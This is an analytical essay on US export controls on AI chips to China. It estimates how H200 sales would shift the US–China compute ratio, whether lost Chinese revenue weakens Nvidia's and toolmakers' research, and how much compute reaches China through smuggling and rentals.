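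Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 suggests that selling China more chips wouldn't end the policy. SemiAnalysis reads the policy as a lasting wish to control every stage from silicon to finished AI. McGuire thought in December 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That looked plausible at the time, but it is less convincing now that Beijing has also limited the H200, a better chip.

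Beijing had little need to protect Huawei's current sales, since Huawei can't meet demand. It may instead have wanted to protect Huawei's software by keeping developers writing for its Ascend chips. If so, Chinese officials agree with Huang that access to Nvidia's chips would slow the move to Chinese ones. But they would then also have a reason to stop Nvidia from selling enough chips to create much lock-in.

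### Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment

The United States restricts both the finished chips that China can buy and the equipment and memory that it needs to make its own. Keeping out Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but the restrictions on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips Huawei can make for them.

SemiAnalysis estimated that without the memory controls, Huawei could have paired all its available logic dies with HBM and made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equal to about 3.8 million H100s. That is over four times Epoch AI's estimate for this year. The figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that nothing else would have constrained production. Still, it suggests that unrestricted access to foreign memory would help Huawei far more than gaining customers from Nvidia's absence does.

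Washington could therefore sell China more chips without helping Huawei make them, as long as it kept the other controls. China would gain compute, and Huawei might lose some developers to Nvidia. Banning Nvidia's chips while letting China buy the best chipmaking equipment would give Huawei both a protected market and the means to supply it. However, selling H200s partly undercuts the memory controls, because each contains a type of HBM that American rules forbid selling to China on its own.

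The evidence that controls provoke self-sufficiency is also clearest for equipment, where Chinese suppliers have gained the most. Taken as a general rule, Huang's argument would favour selling China advanced lithography machines so that its factories stayed dependent on ASML. That might well slow Chinese toolmakers, but it would also remove one of the main limits on Huawei. Controls can encourage Chinese rivals and still hold back production for years, because those rivals first have to learn how to make machines that can replace ASML's.

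The equipment controls have large gaps. SMIC and CXMT have received foreign tools worth tens of billions of dollars, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Japan and the Netherlands have often adopted American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to stockpile. The memory controls also left time for stockpiling, because Washington announced them on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in between.

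Huawei's plan to stack logic dies relies on another gap in the export controls, which don't cover most of the tools for bonding one die to another. They do cover some of the tools needed to stack three or more layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

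## How far would chip sales shift the balance of compute?

If China got the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, America's lead in compute would fall from roughly 13 to 1 to about 11 to 1. A sale of three million, which one researcher modelled in late 2025, would halve that lead. Whether American companies would otherwise have bought the chips makes little difference to the ratio, though it matters a lot to those companies. The effect on AI models is harder to predict, because the best Chinese models are only about three months behind despite China having far less compute.

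### Calculating the lead after a sale

Suppose the seller's side has compute *U*, the buyer's side has *C*, and a sale gives the buyer another *s*. Then:

lead after the sale = (*U* − *d* × *s*) ÷ (*C* + *s*)

Here *d* is the share of the sold chips that the seller's own side would otherwise have bought. If Nvidia can have extra chips made for China, or if no American buyer wants the chips it is selling there, *d* is 0. If every chip sold to China leaves an American order unfilled, *d* is 1.

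Designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At this year's growth of about 2.6-fold, the world has roughly 50 million as of December 2026. If American companies still own 78% of that, *U* is about 40 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, of which 460,000 are legal imports, 450,000 are smuggled and 900,000 are Chinese-made. Huawei's output this year adds about 880,000. Other Chinese designers and further smuggling probably bring the total, *C*, to 3 million or more.

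| H200s sold to China | Lead if *d* = 0 | Lead if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 600,000 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 3 million | 6.7 | 6.2 |

The two columns are close because each chip is a much bigger share of China's compute than of America's. Adding 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's 3 million lowers America's lead by 17%, while removing the same number from America's 40 million lowers it by only another 1.5%. But 600,000 is half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so losing that many would certainly affect an American lab.

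*C*, China's stock of compute, is the least certain number. If it is 5 million H100-equivalents, the lead is only eightfold today, and releasing the 600,000 H200s would reduce it to 7.1-fold.

### The Institute for Progress's scenarios

Most published scenarios compare the chips each side gets in a single year, a balance that sales shift much more than they shift the balance of total stock. The best-known scenarios come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) looked at the B30A, a proposed version of Blackwell for China with half the B300's performance at about half its price.

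The study measured compute in B300-equivalents. It assumed that American designers would make 6.89 million of them in 2026 and Chinese designers 167,000, and that American buyers would get three-quarters of whatever American designers didn't sell to China. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 5.17 million, 31 times as many as China.

| Chips reaching China | Lead if production can expand | Lead if it can't |
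|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all American designers' planned output | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

The 26% figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls. The 45% figure is based on 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking equipment and some foreign toolmakers made well over 40% of their sales in China.

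These results follow from the same formula, with *d* equal to 0 if production can expand and 0.75 if it can't, because American buyers then give up three-quarters of the chips that go to China and buyers in other countries give up the rest. In the 26% case, China gets about 1.13 million B300-equivalents from Nvidia on top of its own 167,000, so the lead is 5.17 ÷ 1.30, or 4.0.

The value of *d* matters more here than in the first table because the sales are a much larger share of the American total. In the most extreme case, which country is ahead depends on *d*.

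The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200. It assumed that Chinese buyers, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies, would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% as much compute per dollar. Unrestricted sales would reduce America's lead in 2026 chips from 21x to between 4.0x and 1.3x. If American labs could use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, the lead would fall from 49x to between 6.7x and 2.1x.

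### Three million H200s

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He considered this cautious because those chips would make up about 9% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 3% in 2027, while China had supplied 20% to 25% of the company's revenue before the export controls. With these sales, China would have gained more compute in 2026 than it could make on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029.

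He also calculated that if Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent split the 2026 sales equally, each would get 750,000 H200s. With the 2027 sales added, any of them could have built a data centre several times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest.

McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that 3 million H200s would at least triple the compute China could add domestically in a year. Current production estimates still support this. If other Chinese designers together make half as much as Huawei, China will add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of its own in 2026, and 3 million H200s would have raised that to 4.3 million.

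Other estimates of demand were somewhat lower. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited an estimate that, without restrictions, demand would exceed 2 million chips in a year. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put unconstrained demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, which would buy 1.5 to 1.9 million chips at the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia reportedly planned to charge.

### What the forecasters got wrong

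The scenarios greatly overestimated sales. Nvidia seems to have sold about 80,000 H200s in the October quarter, which is about 3% of McGuire's figure for the year. The Institute for Progress had expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to narrow, because Chinese companies needed the compute. They did need it, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. The scenarios are still useful for judging what would happen if Beijing let more of the chips in.

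China's own production now looks higher than expected. In March, the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that a million H200s would provide about four times as much compute as China could make in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone would make nearly as much compute as those million chips would have provided.

American production is also expected to beat the earlier forecast. The B30A study projected that Nvidia would make the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in 2026, even after counting Blackwell's 4-bit speed, and Epoch AI now expects 23 million. With more American and Chinese output, a given number of H200s changes the ratio less.

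The chips on offer have changed too. Trump refused to allow the B30A, and the H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's best. The study's conservative cases also assumed that only Nvidia would sell chips to China, because Google and Amazon only rented theirs out. Both have since moved toward selling them, so more American companies could supply China if the US government allowed it.

### Do older chips matter as much?

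*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favoured the sales, argued that they wouldn't squander America's advantage because Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell. The Carnegie Endowment thought it mattered more whether China got a few hundred thousand H200s or several million.

A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, at a price. Matching one eight-chip B300 server in 8-bit arithmetic takes 2.25 H200 servers. By the Institute for Progress's figures, those cost 23% more to buy and use 52% more electricity. Networking costs 2.25 times as much, because it depends on the number of chips. In a typical cluster, servers make up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%:

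(0.71 × 1.23) + (0.19 × 2.25) + (0.10 × 1.52) ≈ 1.45

An H200 cluster costs about 45% more than a B300 cluster with the same computing power (rounded to 50% in the study). A Chinese company could pay the extra cost, perhaps with government help. The H200 is nearly as good value as Blackwell for much inference, though its value can be up to five times worse for large models that have to respond quickly.

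ITIF's argument would be much stronger if labs learned to train in 4-bit arithmetic, because the H200 would then deliver only a fifth as much training compute per dollar as the B300. In December 2025, industry experts knew of no lab that was getting Blackwell's extra speed from 4-bit training.

### Would Americans have bought the chips?

For the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock in late 2025, *d* was probably low. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. An American data centre that is short of electricity has good reason to choose B300s over H200s, since they do about 50% more computation with the same power.

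But American companies still had some interest in H200s. The typical price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even though rents for older chips normally fall. Online prices in the US were $30,000 to $34,000 per chip, so some American buyers might have wanted them at the $27,000 offered to China. But some customers reportedly paid only $17,000 to $19,000 and would have found $27,000 expensive. The Institute for Progress concluded that there was only weak evidence that selling old stock would deprive Americans of chips, and that only private data on orders and prices could settle the question.

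For newly made H200s, *d* was close to 1 or even higher. Nvidia had about 250,000 of them made for China in early 2026. In March it reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing's approval and used the capacity to make Vera Rubin chips for American customers. This is unusually direct evidence that the two products compete for the same capacity.

*d* can exceed 1 because an H200 uses scarce memory less efficiently than a newer chip. It has six memory stacks, and a B200 has eight of the same type. If no more stacks are available, each H200 prevents Nvidia from making three-quarters of a B200:

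compute lost ÷ compute sold = (0.75 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

The figures 4,500 and 1,979 are the two chips' 8-bit speeds in trillions of operations per second. Making the 250,000 new H200s could have reduced the supply of Blackwells to the rest of the world by about 425,000 H100-equivalents. If three-quarters of those would have gone to Americans, *d* is about 1.3. This is an upper limit, since it assumes the memory makers couldn't produce any more memory.

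Packaging is a less direct constraint. The H200 and Blackwell use different versions of CoWoS packaging, though these share some machines, and an outside company, Amkor, reportedly packages most of the chips for China. Logic production overlaps more, because TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. Continuing to make H200s can delay converting a production line to newer chips.

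A shortage of electricity could bring *d* back down. If an American company would only have stored the chips until it had electricity to run them, selling them to China instead doesn't reduce the company's usable compute until the electricity arrives. This holds for a few months at one site, but not for the whole country while many other American buyers have electricity and are waiting for chips.

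Over a longer period, *d* depends on whether Chinese orders lead suppliers to build more factories. According to thezvi, Huang told Patel that the industry can remove any bottleneck except energy within two or three years once it sees the demand. If he's right, steady sales to China might eventually add to world production. But TSMC and the memory makers already have more orders than they can fill, so more orders from China probably wouldn't make them build faster.

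The H200s in Hong Kong already exist, so selling them would use no more memory or factory time. For these chips, *d* is 0 if they would otherwise stay in storage and 1 if Nvidia would bring them back for American cloud providers. The choice between these values changes the final lead only from 11.1 to 10.9, so Washington has little reason to base its decision on *d*.

### Giving American buyers first claim

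The GAIN AI Act, a bill proposed in 2025, would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other restricted countries. It failed to pass late that year. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted part of the idea by requiring exporters to make promises about American supply.

Shortly before that rule came out, Nvidia told reporters that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", as *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips* reported. This was plausible for the chips Nvidia already had, but much less so for new ones. At the time, Nvidia was asking TSMC to make more H200s from the second quarter of 2026, according to Dataconomy's *Nvidia races to fill 2 million chip shortfall for Chinese tech giants* (2026).

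American customers may also lose out through higher prices, even if Nvidia supplies everyone as promised. TechInsights expected that extra Chinese demand could let the company raise prices enough to cover the government's 25% charge.

American buyers' first claim on chips is hard to enforce, partly because whether any of them are waiting depends on the price. If Nvidia charges Americans $32,000 for a chip and Chinese buyers $27,000, an American start-up willing to pay $29,000 won't place an order, and Nvidia can truthfully say that nobody in America is waiting. The GAIN AI Act included a fair-pricing provision to deal with this, but the January rule's supply test covers only delays and factory capacity.

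BIS also needs information that exporters don't have. Nvidia knows its own orders, but it can't know what TSMC would have made for Google or Apple with the same equipment. The Institute for Progress suggests that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* estimates how much memory, packaging and logic capacity each chip uses, which provides an outside check.

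Applied strictly, a first-claim rule would stop nearly all sales of newly made chips during a shortage, because some American customer is always waiting for a product that uses the same parts. BIS still licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, perhaps because it treated the chips as old stock or applied the rule loosely.

Limiting quantity is a more direct way to protect the lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 50% cap in the January rule would allow about 790,000 H200s, and at most around a million. Officials also discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, counting AMD's comparable chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Ten buyers could then have bought up to 750,000 chips in total, but any one company would have struggled to build a giant cluster. The licences reported in August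 allowed up to 100,000 each.

### What a compute lead buys

Labs use compute for training, serving customers and research. Research may use the most, because a lab tries many ideas on smaller models before it commits to a long training run. OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024. A country with more compute can test more ideas, support more labs and run more AI agents. The Carnegie Endowment argues that these advantages compound, since more chips lead to better products, which bring in revenue for more chips and research.

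If the compute used to train the best models determined their quality, a lead in compute would translate directly into a lead in time:

lead in years = ln(lead in compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

McGuire puts that growth at 4.2-fold a year, so a 13-fold lead would amount to about 21 months of growth. Releasing the 600,000 H200s would shorten the lead by six or seven weeks, and selling 3 million by about six months.

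The measured gap in models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. By the formula above, that lag corresponds to the leaders having only about 1.4 times as much compute. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind even though Amazon owns far more compute than the lab that makes Kimi, so having more compute doesn't guarantee a leading model.

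Raschka's comparison is based on benchmark scores. It leaves out models that American labs haven't released, and general benchmarks can miss important differences. For example, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1, completed far fewer steps of a simulated cyberattack than the leading American models. Still, a three-month gap is so much shorter than 21 months that the way each side uses its compute must explain much of the difference.

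### Why are Chinese models so close?

Chinese labs may get more out of each chip. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that it could match the efficiency of American labs, but matching them wouldn't make up for a 13-fold disadvantage, and American labs can copy the methods it publishes. A lab that gets twice as much from each chip also gains twice as much from another 10,000 H200s, which strengthens the case for restriction. The counterargument is that shortages force labs to become efficient, so restrictions gradually become less effective. Efficient labs still want more chips, though, and in December 2025 DeepSeek named compute as its main constraint.

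A lab needs fewer resources to follow its rivals than to lead them. Once it knows an approach has worked elsewhere, it can skip many experiments that would have failed. It can also train its model on answers from a rival's model, a method called distillation, which gives its model some of the rival model's abilities with much less compute than it took to develop them.

Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for experiments, 30 for serving customers and 10 for its final training run. A lab with 15 units could spend 3 on experiments, 2 on serving customers and the same 10 on its final training run. The two labs' models might be similar even though the leader has nearly seven times as much compute.

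If this is the main explanation, restricting chips won't stop a follower from staying only a few months behind. To widen the gap, American labs would have to prevent rivals from collecting their models' answers in bulk, and perhaps publish less. But a follower that relies on the leader's work can't use it to get ahead. With enough chips to run its own experiments, it might overtake the leader, so chip restrictions could help keep China from taking the lead even if they do little to slow its labs while they are behind.

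Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, about a million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's very uncertain estimate. Counting those chips as China's instead of America's would reduce America's lead from 13.3 to 9.8, the same as if China had bought them and *d* were 1. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use them for large-scale training, because sending data over such long distances causes delays. But the delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. If renting explains much of why Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones, a ban on sales will have limited effect unless it also covers renting.

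**Serving users.** American companies use much of their compute for customers, search and advertising, which doesn't directly improve their best models. A Chinese lab that publishes an open model can leave much of the work of running it to others. This can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. But it does make benchmarks a poor measure of what restrictions do. A country short of chips may have an excellent model but be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it, or to run enough agents to speed up its own research.

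The effect of any new chips would then depend heavily on how China divided them. If many companies used 600,000 H200s for inference, the result would mostly be more users and more revenue. If one lab got them all, they would be about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and enough for much larger experiments than Chinese labs can probably run now.

Today's models partly reflect the compute that labs had a year or more ago, when China was less far behind. American clusters had nearly four times the capacity of Chinese ones in the Federal Reserve's July 2025 data, which would equal a lead of about 11 months by the formula above. If this delay is an important part of the explanation, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen during 2027 as labs finish training on the chips they received this year. If the gap stays at about three months, learning from rivals will look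 like a better explanation, and sales of older chips will look less important to the gap in models.

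## Do lost export sales weaken the seller's research?

Losing sales to China hasn't held back Nvidia's research, and it probably won't while chips are scarce. The company earns many times what it spends on research, and other customers want the chips China doesn't buy. Makers of chipmaking equipment and smaller chip designers are more at risk, because some of them get a large share of their revenue from China and can't easily replace it.

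### How a lost sale could shrink a lead

ITIF (2023) argues that lost export sales weaken a chip company's research. A chip costs about as much to design whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a company that loses a large market has less profit to spend on its next design, while its Chinese rivals gain customers and can spend more on theirs. Each step of this argument depends on conditions that may not hold.

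| Step | Holds when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses sales | It has spare capacity, or stock that only China wants | Other customers take the same output |
| Its profit falls | Chinese sales were profitable | A tariff or low price had already taken most of the profit |
| It cuts research | It is short of cash, or the project needs Chinese buyers to pay off | It has spare cash and the project pays off without China |
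| Its lead shrinks | Rivals can turn their own research into products | Something else, such as a lack of factories, holds rivals back |

A company's research depends on its cash when it can't easily raise money elsewhere. It is hard to borrow money for research because a bank can't repossess an unfinished idea or easily judge whether it will work. Small companies therefore often have to pay for research out of current sales. But a company with plenty of cash can fund every project it expects to be profitable.

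Even a rich company may drop a project if the market for it shrinks. Suppose a new chip costs $2 billion to design and would earn $1.8 billion outside China and $0.5 billion in China. The company would gain $300 million with Chinese buyers and lose $200 million without them, so it should cancel the chip if it can't sell to China, even with $50 billion in the bank. But if the chip would earn $20 billion outside China, losing China makes no difference to the decision.

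ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates what American chip companies would lose if they could sell nothing at all to China. Their Chinese sales were about $77 billion in 2024, and they spent 17.7% of their revenue on research, so:

research lost = $77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion a year

The cut that ITIF calculates is about a quarter of the industry's research budget. But the calculation assumes that research falls in line with revenue, which is the point in dispute. It also covers chips for phones, cars and everything else, whereas the controls cover a small part of the market. In ITIF's mildest case, in which companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, research falls by only about $1 billion. Chinese companies would pick up $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales in the first year, and most of the rest would go to South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms.

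### What happened to suppliers that lost customers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best evidence that export controls reduce sales and profits. The researchers matched US lists of restricted Chinese organisations with records of who supplies whom. They then compared American companies whose customers were listed with other American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before each listing to three years after. The financial data covered 655 companies from 2007 to 2022, of which 126 had lost a customer to a listing.

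| Outcome | Change at affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Share price within 20 days | Down 2.5% |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in that part of the study. Affected companies also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. They did not find more customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years. Banks lent them less and charged them more, which matters most to companies that have to borrow to fund their research.

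Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers cut jobs but not capital spending, and suggest that the controls forced short-term savings without changing companies' long-term opportunities. They did not measure research spending, which may also have been spared, but research spending goes largely to salaries, so some of the lost jobs could have been researchers'. CEPA, a Washington think tank, therefore went further than the evidence when it took the study as a sign that controls deprive American companies of "the revenue needed to keep their lead".

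The study is also a poor guide to Nvidia because its financial data end in 2022, just as the controls on AI chips began, and the typical supplier in it could not find new buyers. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later found that mutual funds with more money in affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns. That might eventually make it harder for those suppliers to raise money, but it isn't direct evidence about research either.

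### Did chip companies cut their research?

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending by the 30 leading chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in the two years before and after two sets of export controls. It classed a company as affected by the controls if its managers had said so in calls with investors.

After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies each raised research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the controls of October 2022, affected companies raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. CSIS also read the calls and found no manager who said the controls had reduced innovation.

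The 68% increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how much these companies would have raised research spending without the controls. The controls could have reduced the increase from 78% to 68%, for example. The 2022 controls applied to companies that supplied AI data centres, and ChatGPT came out less than two months later. CSIS gives the AI boom as one likely explanation for the increase, along with government subsidies, close ties to leading customers, and the high profits these companies already made. CSIS also chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it would have missed any that had shrunk and dropped out.

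The study is strong evidence against the claim that export controls made leading chip companies cut their research. It can't rule out that the controls slowed the growth of that research, and it covers a period when demand for AI chips was rising very fast. Its findings are compatible with those of Crosignani and colleagues, because a company that loses revenue from China can still spend more on research if it has other customers or can accept a lower profit.

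### What China is worth to Nvidia

China's share of Nvidia's revenue had been falling for years before the US government halted sales of the H20. The figures below come from Nvidia's accounts and cover sales billed to addresses in China, including Hong Kong. They include graphics cards for games, so they are only a rough guide to AI chip sales.

| Year to late January | Revenue | From China | China's share | Research | Buybacks and dividends |
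|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% | $7.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% | $8.7 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion | $34.5 billion |
| 2026, first nine months | $147.8 billion | $11.3 billion | 8% | $13.0 billion | $37.0 billion |

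Nvidia's research spending doesn't follow its revenue the way ITIF assumes in its model. In the year to January 2023, revenue was flat, Chinese sales fell and profit more than halved, but research spending rose by 39%. Over the next two years, revenue grew almost fivefold, while research spending less than doubled. The company seems to set its research budget according to the products it plans to make rather than as a fixed share of its sales.

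The loss of H20 sales in 2025 is a more direct test, though there is no comparison company. Nvidia reported that its research spending in the nine months to October 2025 was still 41% higher than a year earlier. It gave shareholders $37 billion over the same period, according to Quiver Quantitative, almost three times what it spent on research.

China matters even less to Nvidia's finances now. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. In the quarter to October, licensed data-centre sales to China were about 2% of total revenue. At Nvidia's usual margin, and after a 25% tariff, those sales would have earned about $1.2 billion in profit. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders and spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research. It could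 have made up for losing the Chinese profit by cutting buybacks and dividends by about 4%.

An open Chinese market would be worth much more. In November 2025, Huang estimated it at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. With the same margin and tariff, Nvidia would earn about $25 billion a year from it, or two-thirds of its current operating expenses.

Nvidia probably wouldn't spend much of the lost export revenue on research, because it already has more cash than its research needs. At the end of October it had board approval to buy back another $227 billion of shares, and it plans to finish by January 2028, according to 刘蕊 (2026) in *英伟达财报电话会*. That is about $45 billion a quarter. Its research is probably limited more by the number of good engineers it can hire than by money.

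Much of the $50 billion would also replace other sales. Kress told investors in November that customers were using all their Nvidia chips and that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion this quarter, up from $115.8 billion, without any data-centre compute sales to China, according to secwatch.observer, though the quarter has an extra week. During a shortage like this, Nvidia would earn much extra money from China only by selling existing stock.

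Selling to China also takes some research effort. Nvidia's engineers had to redesign several chips to fit under the American limits, and in 2025 the company announced a research centre in Shanghai and plans for another China-only chip, according to the Congressional Research Service. If losing China does damage Nvidia's lead, the cause is more likely to be Chinese developers moving to Huawei's software than a shortage of money for research.

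### Which companies should worry?

Toolmakers, the companies that make chipmaking equipment, are more exposed to lost export sales. Some of them made well over 40% of their sales in China in 2024. To see how much this share matters, suppose a toolmaker and a small chip designer both keep half their revenue after production costs. The toolmaker spends $1.5 billion a year on research and $800 million on other operating expenses, and the designer spends $250 million and $150 million.

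| Company | Sales | China's share | Operating profit | Operating profit without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, October 2026 quarter | $115.8 billion | 2% | $77.5 billion | About $76 billion |
| Toolmaker, one year | $10 billion | 40% | $2.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Small chip designer, one year | $1 billion | 50% | $100 million | Loss of $150 million |

The toolmaker could keep its research going, but it would have little money left for buybacks or a bad year. The designer would have to borrow, sell shares or cut research, and its bank might well become less willing to lend just when it needed the money. For a company like the designer, ITIF's argument is probably right.

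Current figures may overstate the danger to toolmakers. Chinese factories have been stockpiling, so some of their orders would have ended anyway. TSMC and the memory makers are also expanding quickly and need many of the same machines. The 2022 controls covered some equipment as well as AI chips, but CSIS did not report separate results for toolmakers, so some of them may have done worse than the average it reported.

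ITIF's figures are little help in finding other companies exposed to lost export sales. They show American firms supplying about half of China's purchases of each type of chip (logic, memory and analogue), which is implausible for memory because South Korean companies are much stronger there.

If export controls did threaten a company's research, the government could fund some of that research. Crosignani and colleagues suggest combining controls with policies that raise demand at home, and point to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which authorised $280 billion for American research and manufacturing. Subsidies cost taxpayers money and can go to companies that don't need them. But they don't give China more compute, and the government can direct them to research, whereas Nvidia can spend its profits from China on buybacks.

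### If demand elsewhere fell

The argument for selling to China would be stronger in a slump. Nvidia would have chips that nobody else wanted, so each sale to China would add revenue instead of replacing another sale. Nvidia's supply commitments also make a slump more dangerous for the company than it would have been a few years ago.

Even so, Nvidia's sales would have to fall very far before it couldn't afford its research. In the October quarter it spent about $29 billion on production and $9 billion on operating expenses. If it couldn't reduce either, revenue would have to fall by two-thirds, to about $38 billion, before it stopped covering them. Taxes and any payments on Nvidia's guarantees would add to these costs, so a smaller fall would be enough. At that point, a Chinese market worth $12.5 billion a quarter would be very valuable to the company, if Beijing allowed the sales.

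A slump would also make new chips less profitable, so Nvidia might cut research even if it had the money. Smaller companies would reach that point much earlier, especially toolmakers, because chip factories can postpone buying machines. CSIS recommends that the government regularly study the economic effects of its controls. That makes sense because the same rule could cost a company almost nothing during a shortage and a large part of its research budget two years later in a slump.

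## How much compute do restricted buyers get anyway?

Chinese companies get a lot of compute that American controls were meant to deny them, perhaps half of all they use. Some comes from diversion, in which legally sold chips end up with buyers who aren't allowed to have them. Probably more comes from remote access, which means renting chips located in other countries. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, when the US government began requiring licences for chips used in large rentals.

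### Estimating diversion from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total separately from the chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and from the smuggled chips bought in China.

The criminal cases and press investigations of 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that computing power. US prosecutors have charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000 of the alleged total.

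Epoch AI then adjusted for chips that never reached China, for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that arrived × accuracy of the allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro equipment arrived, and possibly none of Megaspeed's. Taking three-quarters of the Supermicro equipment and half of Megaspeed's, plus all the smaller cases, leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle values for accuracy and detection are 80% and 25%:

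190,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess based on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. The same calculation gives 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and 190,000 at 80%. Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, and two large schemes dominate the list, so 25% may be too low.

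Epoch AI's estimate from the buyers' end multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 dealers and the *New York Times* nearly 100. Sales per dealer are much less certain, so the estimate uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the 2025 halt in H20 sales. After adding chips that users obtained without a dealer, this method gives a median of 700,000.

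Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply-side one. It acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the range. The published lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000). Some cases also appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range is probably a little wider than the published one.

China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the time. Smuggling therefore supplied a median estimate of about 35% of the compute in China, with a range of 19% to 57%.

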